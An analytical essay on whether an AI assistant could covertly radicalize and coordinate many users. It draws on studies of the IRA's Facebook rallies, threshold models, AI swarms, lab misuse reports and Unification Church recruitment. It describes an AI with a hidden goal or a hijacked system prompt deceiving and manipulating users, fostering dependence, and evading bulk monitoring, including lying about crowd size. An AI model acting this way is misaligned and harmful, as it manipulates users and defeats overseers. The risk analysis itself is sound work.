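# Could a deployed AI assistant covertly radicalize and coordinate many of its users at once?

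## The threat and the six conditions it depends on

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text. ChatGPT and Gemini are well-known examples, and companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, are another kind. People talk to assistants about their work, health worries, marriages and politics, mostly in private. Covert mass radicalization is a possible abuse of these conversations in which whoever controls the assistant, or the model itself, makes many users dependent, moves their beliefs towards an extreme, and gets them to act together, while each user believes the decision was their own.

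### How an assistant reaches its users

A developer trains the model, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. An operator, the company or person that runs the assistant, then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users normally do not see. The system prompt can give the assistant a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid, and it could just as easily give it a position to take on an election. OpenAI and Google are both developers and operators, while the maker of a small companion app may rent a model from a developer and write little more than the system prompt. Many assistants also have memory, which means that the software stores notes on earlier conversations, such as a user's mention of a divorce, and supplies them to the model in later ones.

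A change to the weights or the system prompt can therefore reach every user of an assistant at about the same time, as users of xAI's Grok found in 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users and announces that outside developers can now launch products to them inside ChatGPT, so more parties can shape what a user reads. Google reported in August that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). Meta claimed a billion a month for Meta AI in May 2025 and has given no total since, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The same source gives 117 million a month for Grok in March 2026 and an outside estimate of 245 million for Anthropic's Claude in May.

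These counts are hard to compare because some are weekly and some monthly. They also differ from outside estimates. Sensor Tower, a measuring firm that applies one method to every app, put Gemini at 662 million in May, when Google was announcing 900 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's figure may count the same person more than once, through second accounts or cleared browser cookies. Even half of OpenAI's figure would be 600 million people a week.

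### Who could turn an assistant against its users

The operator has the easiest job, since editing the system prompt may be enough. A government that can pressure the operator could have it make the same edit. The operator also typically keeps the conversation logs, so it can see which users respond and adjust its approach.

An insider or an outsider could instead compromise the model by secretly altering its training data, its training or its weights. The operator may then be as much a victim as the users. Such an attacker usually cannot read the conversations afterwards, so they would have to decide in advance what the model will do and what will trigger it, and then hope that events fit the plan.

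The threat might also arise without any human intending it. Training might leave a model with an aim that nobody chose, and the model might pursue it in conversation without disclosing it. An undisclosed aim of this kind is a hidden goal, whatever its source. A model acting alone would find coordination difficult, because each conversation normally runs separately and one copy of the model has no access to what another is saying. But because the copies share their weights, they might respond in the same way to the same date or piece of news without communicating.

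### Six conditions, and an invented case

Whoever is in control, the threat needs six things:

1. Control of the assistant: someone, or the model itself, can steer what it tells users, and keep steering.
2. Power to change beliefs: conversations with it shift what a fair number of users think.
3. Dependence: users rely on it for support or decisions and find it hard to give up.
4. Movement from belief to costly action: some of those users do something that takes time or money, or puts them at risk.
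5. Coordination: they act at the same time or towards the same end.
6. Escape from detection: nobody able to stop the scheme notices it soon enough.

Suppose a company runs a companion app with ten million users in one country, and its owner wants a planned power line abandoned. The owner has the system prompt changed so that the assistant treats the line as a health hazard that officials are hiding. Over six months of evening conversations, one user in ten, or a million people, comes to believe this. Many of them have stopped asking anyone else about such things, because the assistant is always available and nearly always agrees with them. The assistant then begins remarking to each of them separately that decent people ought to obstruct the work, and that the first Monday in May would be the day to do it. One believer in a hundred goes, so ten thousand people arrive at the building sites,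 some with bolt cutters. No regulator has noticed anything, and each person thinks that coming was their own idea.

Control and detection work like gates in this story. If the owner never gets the instruction into the assistant, nothing follows. If an engineer finds it in the second month, one deletion withdraws it from all ten million users, which is more than anyone can do about a pamphlet. (Late discovery is worth less, since people keep their beliefs after the assistant has changed its tune.)

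The power to change beliefs and the movement to action are more like factors in a multiplication. If the assistant persuaded one user in a thousand instead of one in ten, a hundred people would turn up at the building sites, which would be only a nuisance for the police. But a large enough audience makes up for weak persuasion. At the same rates, an assistant with 600 million users would send out 6,000 people. Dependence raises both rates because it keeps users in the conversation and away from other views, but a scheme could still work, though less well, without much of it.

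If coordination fails, ten thousand people act on different days and in different places. A blockade would then fail, but scattered violence may still do serious harm.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A million believers need a shared date, such as one Monday in May, to gather as a crowd. But putting the same date into a million conversations would give bulk monitoring, the automated analysis of many conversations together, its best chance of finding it. A cautious controller could be vaguer about the date, but the crowd would be smaller.

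### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behavior by communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly by researchers at Google, distinguishes it from coercion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but an assistant can also manipulate a user without saying anything untrue, for example by playing on the user's loneliness.

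El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good science on exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Developers also can't simply train assistants not to persuade, since many people want to be talked into losing weight or practicing a language.

A hidden goal makes it even harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. An assistant could make only true statements about the power line but pick all of them from one side. Any single reply would pass as rational persuasion, but after half a year of them the user would be badly misled. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion can cause harm when a person lacks important information, such as when someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.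 In the power line case, the user also doesn't know that the assistant has an aim. The whole series seems to be manipulation even if no sentence in it is, and a check that judges replies one at a time would miss it.

### From extreme opinions to extreme acts

If the assistant does change minds, how much action follows? In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) reviewed fifteen years of terrorism research and concluded that "radicalization" had been used to mean both a change in opinion and a change in action, which they draw as two separate pyramids.

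The base of the opinion pyramid is people who do not care about a cause. Above them are sympathizers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, then people who do justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to use it. The base of the action pyramid is people who do nothing for the cause. Above them are activists, who act legally, then radicals, who break the law, and at the top terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, moving up or down, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other.

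Far more people hold radical ideas than act on them. In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain saw suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam as sometimes or often justified. That comes to about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action. Their working figure is therefore that 99% of people with radical ideas never act, which is why the invented case has one believer in a hundred acting. The figure is rough and comes from one movement and from acts that can get a person killed or imprisoned. A larger share would presumably take part in less dangerous acts, such as blocking a road.

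People also act without holding the ideas. They follow a friend or lover into a group, seek status or revenge, or take one small step after another. The terrorism researcher Sageman, whose work McCauley and Moskalenko review, traced 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that family and friendship links were the key to how they came to act. Means and opportunity matter too. Humam al-Balawi, who later bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, wrote violent posts online for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

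For an assistant this is mostly a handicap, because it can supply any number of opinions but opinions are already plentiful. Two parts of the model are less reassuring. The first is unfreezing, McCauley and Moskalenko's term for a loss of social connection that opens a person to new people and ideas and strengthens every other pull towards action. Companion apps probably attract many people in that state, and a user devoted to an assistant might do for its sake what others have done for a friend's. This is a guess, since Sageman's links were between humans. The second is the lone attacker, who moves from grievance to violence without a group. McCauley and Moskalenko treat such people as rare, and as a real difficulty for their model. Someone alone with a chatbot looks more like a lone attacker than like a member of a cell.

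### A private conversation and a public feed

Earlier worries about mass manipulation were largely about social media, where a false story is public and a journalist, a rival or a relative can answer it. Only the user sees a conversation with an assistant while it is happening, so only the user can contradict the assistant. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why such conversations carry a new kind of risk: the system can adjust its approach to each reply, long exchanges allow influence in steps too small to notice, and there are far too many conversations for people to review.

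Users do not see each other's conversations either. Two neighbors might have the same talk about the power line every night for months and never find out. Only the operator, whose servers may hold both conversations, could notice the pattern, and that doesn't help if the operator is responsible for it.

The same isolation also deprives the controller of several radicalizing forces that McCauley and Moskalenko describe, such as the drift of like-minded groups towards extremes, because these require members to know about one another. Their later chapter, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), gives more weight to perceived public opinion, which can encourage or restrain political violence. People on a social media feed infer public opinion from likes and replies, some of them fake, but in a private chat they have only the assistant's claims. An assistant could claim that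 thousands of others feel the same, but a user about to risk arrest may well want to meet a few of them, and once users start looking for each other, the scheme is no longer private.

### Whether it has happened

No case of the whole threat appears to have been documented by early December 2026. That absence is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes, since a scheme that met the sixth condition would not be on record. The known cases each lack several of the conditions. In August 2026 OpenAI disrupted a campaign of apparently Russian origin, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*, but the campaign ran on social media, with a supposed think tank behind it, rather than through ChatGPT's private conversations with its users. People attached to OpenAI's model GPT-4o did act together, but openly. Research on chatbots and violence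 has also looked at users one at a time. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) discusses the Christchurch Call Foundation's test of 11 chatbots, which examined what happens when a person brings a chatbot a grievance.

The closest thing to a mass case has no known instigator. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez examined hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were getting people to do. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a version of the same investigation, describes people who posted on behalf of AI personas that claimed to be sentient and shared a half-religious doctrine about "the Spiral". In *A Religion With No Church* (2026), Brinsa retells a report in *The Verge* that some of these users tried to start communities, newsletters and websites, or built custom bots to keep the doctrine alive.

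So beliefs shifted, and some people gave real time to the cause. As far as anyone knows, control was missing. Secrecy was missing too, because these people posted in public, which is how Lopez could find them. They did not act together on a set day, and many of the accounts drew little or no response. Lopez's method cannot show how many users were affected, or what they believed before the chats. The similarity between the personas is the most relevant finding for a model with aims of its own, because it suggests that similar conversations can push strangers in a similar direction without anyone giving orders. But users could also have produced much of that similarity by reading and copying each other's posts.

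## How Russian fake accounts called real rallies, and what AI adds

The people who posted about the Spiral had no known controller and no set day to act. Ten years earlier, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) in St. Petersburg, Russia, had drawn people to events on set days without using a chatbot. It paid staff to pose as ordinary people on social media. Between 2015 and 2017 they ran Facebook pages under invented American identities and used 13 of them to announce 129 events, many of them political rallies in American cities. Real Americans came to some of these events without knowing who had invited them.

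### An audience first, then the politics

The US Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the IRA after the 2016 election, reported that its employees worked to quotas. One former employee had to produce five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and at least 150 comments per shift. Another recalled writing about cakes and favorite songs, and occasionally adding a claim that the government in Kiev was fascist. By July 2016, more than 80 people worked in the department that dealt with the United States.

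They built each Facebook page around an identity. Heart of Texas was for people who wanted the state to secede, Blacktivist for Black Americans angry about police brutality, and Being Patriotic for conservatives. Most of the posts were ones a real group of that kind might have published. The committee quotes six posts from one week on Army of Jesus, a page that eventually had 216,000 followers. Five are devotional. The other, published a week before the election, announced that Hillary Clinton had approved the removal of God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The committee calls a post like that "payload content", and the harmless posts were meant to attract people who would trust such content.

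Before using the fake accounts, their operators spent months gaining real followers for them, as Senator Mark Warner explains in Burr and Warner's *Opening Statements* (2017). The pages ended up with about 3.3 million followers, and Facebook estimated that 126 million Americans might have seen something from them, mostly because other people had shared it. For comparison, Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, said at the same hearing that Facebook had placed 33 trillion items in Americans' feeds over roughly the same period.

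### From free hot dogs to a street in Houston

In the spring of 2015, IRA employees advertised free hot dogs in New York to test whether they could get people to show up in person. According to the Russian news outlet RBC, whose investigation the committee cites, enough people responded that the employees began to use Facebook's event pages in earnest. An event page gives a time and place and shows how many users have said they are going.

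The best-known result came on May 21, 2016. Heart of Texas announced a noon rally outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston to stop the "Islamization" of Texas. United Muslims of America, another IRA page, announced a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported when a senator released the advertisements. Neither page's advertisements mentioned the other rally. Two groups met outside the center and shouted at each other, and local news organizations covered it live. Advertising both rallies cost the IRA about $200.

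Few people came. Houston Press reported about ten protesters, one of them in a "White Lives Matter" T-shirt, and 60 counter-protesters. KHOU, a local television station, reported about a dozen protesters and quoted a counter-protester who said his side had "about 135 people." Heart of Texas's staff were in St. Petersburg, so none of them attended.

The IRA probably did not draw both crowds. The man KHOU quotes belonged to the Houston Socialist Movement, a local group, and he describes the counter-protest as that group's work. Many of the 60 or 135 counter-protesters may have come because they had heard about the Heart of Texas rally, without ever seeing the second Russian page. The dozen people at the Heart of Texas rally are easier to attribute to the IRA. About 12,000 people saw the promotion for that rally, according to Business Insider, so roughly one viewer in a thousand came. In the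 invented power line case, the assumed rate was one in a hundred, but among people who already believed in the cause, not people who had only seen an advertisement. The $200 leaves out wages, and the wider project that funded the IRA spent more than $1.25 million a month.

Facebook later gave the Senate totals for all 129 events, which Bangor Daily News' *Russians got thousands of Americans to RSVP for phony political events* (2018) quotes. About 338,300 accounts viewed an event, 25,800 marked themselves as interested, and 62,500 marked themselves as going. Those going made up nearly one in five viewers, or about 480 accounts per event. But marking yourself as going takes only a click, and Facebook had no data on whether the events took place. CNN (2018) had found evidence that Americans attended some of them. The special counsel Robert Mueller reported that some rallies seem to have drawn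 few people or none and others hundreds, in a passage that KUT's *Confederate rally in Houston cited in Mueller report* (2019) reproduces.

RBC's investigation found that the IRA also spent about $80,000 to support 100 American activists, who organized some 40 protests. For rallies in Florida, the IRA paid people to portray Clinton as a prisoner in a cage on the back of a truck. These people knew they were organizing something, but they didn't know for whom.

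The IRA did not hide the campaign especially well. Its staff paid for almost all the advertisements in rubles, and every event was public. Yet Facebook did not announce that it had found the campaign until September 2017, more than two years after the hot dog event.

### Did the posts change anyone's mind?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the IRA's other large audience. They had survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and a record of the posts that appeared in their feeds in between. They could therefore test whether people who received more Russian posts changed their views more.

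Most users received almost no posts from the Russian accounts. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of all exposure, and ten percent for 98%. Those who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts from these accounts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

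Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They could rule out a change of more than a fifth of a standard deviation on 17 of 18 measures of attitude, but a small effect remains possible. Their estimate for voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, the candidate the IRA was trying to help, and the range around that estimate includes zero.

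Eady and colleagues do not call their estimates causal, because nobody was randomly assigned to see the posts. They knew which posts had appeared in users' feeds but not which ones users had read. They also studied Twitter, whereas the IRA called most of its rallies through Facebook, and they did not measure whether anyone went to a protest. An earlier study by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) likewise found no sign of changed attitudes among Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts. Eady and colleagues point out that it covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

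The lack of persuasion is consistent with a dozen people turning up in Houston. Strong Republicans had little room to move towards Trump, so a campaign that mostly reaches them will change few votes, but they are the right people to reach for a rally. Heart of Texas only had to find people who already resented a mosque and give them an address and a time. A covert organizer can therefore do without much power to change beliefs, the second of the six conditions, wherever enough people already hold the relevant belief.

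### Why a crowd has to see itself

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation for why one call to protest would bring hundreds of people and another nobody. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of rioters they need to see before joining in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters.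 The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but there would be one vandal instead of 100 rioters.

Granovetter got a similar result for a crowd of 100 whose thresholds are less neatly spaced, following a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people act if the standard deviation is 12.2, but nearly everybody does if it is very slightly larger. Opinion surveys would not help tell these crowds apart. The IRA monitored its turnouts closely, but it presumably could not have predicted which of its events would be empty.

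Under this model, someone who controls an assistant would need only one lie to repair the broken chain. If one of the two people with threshold 2 hears, falsely, that two others have started, she joins, the other then sees two real rioters and joins too, and the rest follow. An assistant that had talked to all 100 for months might have a good idea of whom to tell. But one lie is enough only because everyone after her can see the rioters in the square. Users at home on their phones see nobody, so the assistant would have to tell nearly all of them the same lie, at least until they were in the street.

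Those users lack what the political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), calls common knowledge. People who will act only together must each know the plan, know that the others know it, know that the others know that they know it, and so on. Suppose two neighbors would each block a road only if the other came too. If each gets a private letter about the plan, both may stay home, since neither can tell whether the other got a letter or believed it. If they hear the plan announced in the same room, each can see the other listening. Chwe uses this idea to explain public ceremonies and why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that many others are watching.

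A Facebook event page easily creates common knowledge. A visitor sees that 200 people are going and knows that those 200 can see the same page. In a private chat, the user has only the assistant's word that others are going and have been told the same thing, and must also trust that thousands of strangers believed it.

Some actions don't need a crowd, such as sabotage by someone working alone. Some experiments have used chatbots to try to get people to sign petitions, and a signature counts even if the signer knows nothing about the other signers. The power line blockade, however, would fail without common knowledge or some substitute for it.

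### How an assistant might get round this

The crudest substitute is trust. A user who has relied on an assistant for a year might accept "thousands are coming" as readily as a list of names. If few people then appear, those with high thresholds will go home, having learned that the assistant was wrong. If many appear, they are likely to ask one another how they heard about the event and soon discover that they all had the same app. That discovery would probably prevent a second blockade, though it might come too late to prevent the first.

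The assistant could also send its users to a public event page. This would give them real common knowledge, but journalists and the police could read the page too. The IRA's record suggests that this risk is smaller than it sounds, because eighteen months passed before the public learned who had called the Houston rally. A visible event is not suspicious in itself, but the controller would need to hide its connection to the assistant, which any user with a saved conversation could reveal.

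Using a date that is already public looks hardest to catch. Other people call protests all the time, and everyone knows when an election result or a court verdict is due. An assistant that encouraged its users to attend something already in the news would not need to create common knowledge or plant a strange date in a million conversations. The evidence would be statistical, such as the assistant raising the subject unprompted far more often than its rivals. The controller would also have much less say, since someone else would have chosen the day, the place and the cause.

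Users can also find each other. Some did so in public when they campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to save a model they loved. But a controller who relied on users finding each other would soon lose much of the control.

### Forging the crowd

AI could also be used to fake the crowd itself, using what *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) calls a swarm. The paper defines this as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms at once. One person with a swarm could run thousands of personas, while the IRA needed hundreds of employees on 12-hour shifts. That person could also have the personas test many versions of a message to see which works.

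Schroeder and colleagues worry most about what they call synthetic consensus. If apparently independent people in many communities express the same view, others conclude that most people hold it and adjust their opinions to fit in. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms might also tip people from holding an opinion to acting on it, perhaps by working at the edges of social networks, where mobilization often starts. In Granovetter's terms, a swarm would make it look as if enough people had already joined to meet others' thresholds. It would also fake the event page, adding a few hundred invented people who say they are "going" and discuss where to park.

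That part of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional, and they report no case in which a swarm drew a crowd onto the street. They discuss Eady's findings as evidence that human-run operations were slow and expensive, which AI could change. They seem right about the cost, but it is less clear that cost was the IRA's main problem. Its posts went mostly to people who already agreed with them, and were a small part of what those people read. More posts would increase that share, but only better targeting would reach more people who didn't already agree.

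Fake crowds also become less effective as people learn about them. Schroeder and colleagues expect users who realize how much online speech is artificial to trust it less and to retreat into private groups. Someone who suspects that most of the names on an event page belong to bots will want to hear from a friend before risking arrest. This distrust would hurt honest organizers too.

A swarm would be harder to detect than older botnets. Platforms have usually looked for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be a coincidence, such as posting the same text at the same minute, but a swarm can vary its wording and posting times. Genuine protest movements also often produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the swarm might also flag genuine protesters.

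### What the laboratories have caught

AI companies publish reports on people who misuse their models, and the influence operations in these reports have mostly had small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and wrote posts complaining that data centers were raising household electricity bills. Its operators seem to have worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, and they stressed believable personas with daily lives in their planning documents, much as the IRA had. The other group criticized American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no reaction, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale,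 a six-step measure of how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

The Russian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in August did somewhat better. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the supposed think tank behind it, the International Burke Institute, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Typical posts promoting the institute got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of the third category. Follower counts are weak evidence of influence, and some of the Telegram followers may be fake.

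An operation that Anthropic found in 2025 came closer to a swarm. Its operators sold political messaging to clients and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 social media accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). Claude wrote the posts and decided how the accounts should engage with other users. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts in several languages. None of the content went viral, but AiNews notes that the operators were aiming for long, steady contact and moderate-sounding views, so counting viral posts would not show whether they succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August, still lists influence operations among its seven kinds of harm.

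These reports are probably too reassuring, because a company sees only the people who use its own models. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a user tied to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The progress reports suggested a program with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. OpenAI learned of the program through these editing requests, but it could not directly observe what the program's own models wrote or how many people read it.

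### A stranger's post and a familiar assistant

In all these cases, the campaigners used ChatGPT or Claude as a tool to write posts or manage accounts, then put the results in front of strangers who had no reason to care. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly reports that the people OpenAI catches typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Most of the campaigns failed at the first step, getting anybody's attention.

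An assistant already has that attention, because its users open it themselves, ask it questions and wait for the reply. No news organization is posting 25 times as much in the same window. The low engagement in the laboratories' reports is therefore weak evidence about what a corrupted assistant could do. Eady's result is also hard to apply to an assistant, since it concerns scattered posts that people mostly came across by accident.

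Someone who controlled both an assistant and a swarm of fake accounts would have both users' trust and a visible crowd, but each conversation in which the assistant pointed users to the fake crowd would be a clue to who was behind it.

The campaigners in the OpenAI reports had to send their requests through another company's servers, and OpenAI observes that even a minor use of AI can lead investigators to the whole operation. A small companion app that rents its model runs a similar risk, but an operator that trains and hosts its own model has no supplier that might notice.

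## How the Unification Church recruited, and how few joined

The Internet Research Agency asked the Texans for an hour or two of their time. Breaking the law, or working for a cause for months, would take far more commitment. The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Korea, got that commitment from strangers in America and Britain. One member in London was a Cambridge history graduate who had given up good career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street. He believed that Moon was the Messiah and was prepared to marry someone he had never met. Researchers studied how the church recruited such people, and two of them also counted how many people it failed to recruit.

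### Seven steps

The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, described the church's first American followers, whom they observed closely from early 1962 to mid-1963. They changed every name, including the church's, but Breschel's encyclopedia entry on Lofland identifies the group. It had 21 converts by the end of that period. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15, and all 15 had met the same seven conditions:

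1. Tension: the person has felt some frustration sharply and for a long time. One convert, Merwin, had dropped out of college and then gone bankrupt.
2. A religious outlook: the person explains problems in religious terms. A former soldier who half believed in a psychiatric explanation kept moving between the group's house and a hospital ward, and never converted.
3. Seeking: ordinary churches have disappointed the person, who is looking for something else.
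4. A turning point: the person meets the group just after a move, an illness, a failed exam or the loss of a job.
5. Affection: the person becomes attached to at least one member.
6. Weak outside ties: nobody outside the group is close enough, and knows enough, to hold the person back.
7. Intensive interaction: the person spends every day among committed members, usually by moving in with them.

Recruits usually grew fond of members before they accepted the doctrine. The missionary who brought it to America, whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, recalled being happy among Moon's followers in Korea before she could accept their message. Lofland and Stark describe the last stage of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." The friendships often predated contact with the church. Miss Lee won over a housewife, who was followed by two of her neighbors, then one neighbor's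 husband, and then his workmate.

Ties to people outside the group could stop a conversion that was well under way. A newly married student had grown close to Miss Lee and begun to accept the doctrine, but his wife could not. One night before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He had chosen his wife, although he went on believing for months. Most converts had no such person nearby, or did not tell that person about the group. A German immigrant who was devoted to his mother did not write to her about his new faith until months after he had settled into it.

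People who met the first six conditions became what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts. They sincerely professed the doctrine but did little about it, like the people in McCauley and Moskalenko's two pyramids who hold an opinion without acting on it. Total converts gave the church their time, wages and homes. Daily contact with other members separated the two groups. Miss Lee's first five American believers remained verbal converts for many months, until she moved into the house of one couple, a short walk from the others. The German immigrant's sister resisted moving in for 11 months. Two months after she moved in, she was wholly committed, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

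The model describes only 15 people in one tiny group, and a researcher who looks for a frustration and a recent turning point can find them in almost anyone's past. Breschel notes that Lofland later said he had not meant the model for wider use. The finding about daily contact rests on a comparison between believers who moved in and those who did not, but the ones who agreed to move may already have been keener.

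### Counting the guests

The British sociologist Eileen Barker began her study at the church's invitation. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she recounts spending about two years negotiating her terms, which included outside funding and a complete list of British members. She then lived in the church's centers for days or weeks at a time, and tracked what became of more than a thousand people who signed up for its live-in workshops in and around London in 1979. She published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Around the same time as Barker's research, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 workshop guests in Los Angeles, and published his results in 1980.

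These workshops relied on attention. Members never left a guest alone and paid constant compliments, according to a 1984 review of Barker's book in The Spectator. Guests could leave, and most did. Barker found no evidence that the church confined them or kept them from sleeping, and little chanting or ecstasy, according to a summary by the economist Laurence Iannaccone quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*.

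*Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) gives the percentages from both studies. The numbers of people below are approximations calculated from those percentages.

| Stage | Share of guests | Barker's 1,017 | Galanter's 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to the two-day workshop | 100% | 1,017 | 104 |
| Went on to the seven-day workshop | 29–30% | 300 | 30 |
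| Went on to the 21-day workshop | 17–18% | 180 | 18 |
| Joined full-time | 8–9% | 80–90 | 8 or 9 |
| Still full-time after one year | 5% | 50 | no figure |
| Still full-time after two years | 4% | 40 | no figure |

The two studies' figures agree closely up to the point of joining. Only the British study has figures for how many people stayed. More than half of those who joined in that study had left within two years, without anyone removing them.

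Workshop guests were already an unusual group, since Barker estimated that about one in 100 people whom members approached in the street agreed to attend. If 4% of these guests were still members two years later, the church kept one person for every 2,500 it approached. Saul Levine, a Toronto psychiatrist who studied several hundred young people in various kinds of radical groups, estimated that one in 500 people approached joined, and that more than 90% of those who joined returned home within two years.

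A third measure is the share of all visitors to a church center who were still involved two years later. Accounts of Barker's findings differ on this figure. Anthony and Robbins give a maximum of 0.05%, while Iannaccone gives under 0.5%. The larger figure seems more likely, because 0.05% would mean that only about one visitor in 80 went on to a workshop.

According to Anthony and Robbins, Barker found that isolated, drifting, unhappy young adults tended either not to join or to leave soon after. Those who stayed had been raised more religiously than the comparison groups and did well on measures of psychological stability. Galanter found that 90% of the members he studied had already belonged to another new religious movement. The church seems to have kept people who were looking for something like it, and it had to meet a great many others to find them.

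### The dispute over "brainwashing"

By the mid-1970s, many parents believed that groups like the Unification Church had taken over their children's minds. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult sons and daughters and argue them out of their faith. The word "brainwashing" had become popular during the Korean War, largely through Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA publicist who claimed that communists could turn a prisoner into a human robot.

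Clinicians who saw former members and their families made a more careful case. The psychologist Margaret Singer led an American Psychological Association task force that produced a draft, *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986). They argue that groups can lead people to make harmful, badly informed decisions that those people believe are voluntary and good for them. The techniques listed in the report include cutting members off from friends and family, controlling what they hear, and making them totally dependent on the group. Singer and colleagues also describe "cultic relationships", in which someone deliberately makes another person dependent, and which can arise in therapy or business as well as religion.

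That description would fit the owner of the companion app in the invented power line case fairly well. But the evidence for the description was thin. Singer and colleagues concede that there was no reliable data for comparing harm inside and outside these groups, and that conclusions had to rest on anecdotes and groups that had caught researchers' attention. The association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report in May 1987, according to an editorial note published with the draft.

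Most sociologists who studied the groups took the other side. Barker concluded from her figures that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed. The sociologist Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, points to the groups' small size. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members, and another group, The Family, had about 3,000 adult members left after 57,000 people had joined it over 25 years. Anthony and Robbins add that former members were more likely to say they had been brainwashed if they had been forcibly removed or had spent time among the group's opponents. Clinicians probably met an unusually large number of such people.

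The drop-out figures refute Hunter, since a method that turned people into robots would not lose 70% of its subjects after one weekend. But much of Singer's complaint still holds, because a method can be manipulative without working on most people, just as a swindle that fools one customer in 25 is still a swindle. Lofland and Stark report that the early American group recruited mainly by going to other religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers, which was plainly deceptive.

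It is also not obvious that 4% is a small number, since the church started with a two-day visit and was asking people to give up their jobs and homes. Neither study can show how much of that 4% the workshops caused. To find out, the church would have had to turn away some willing guests at random, so that researchers could see how many joined something similar anyway.

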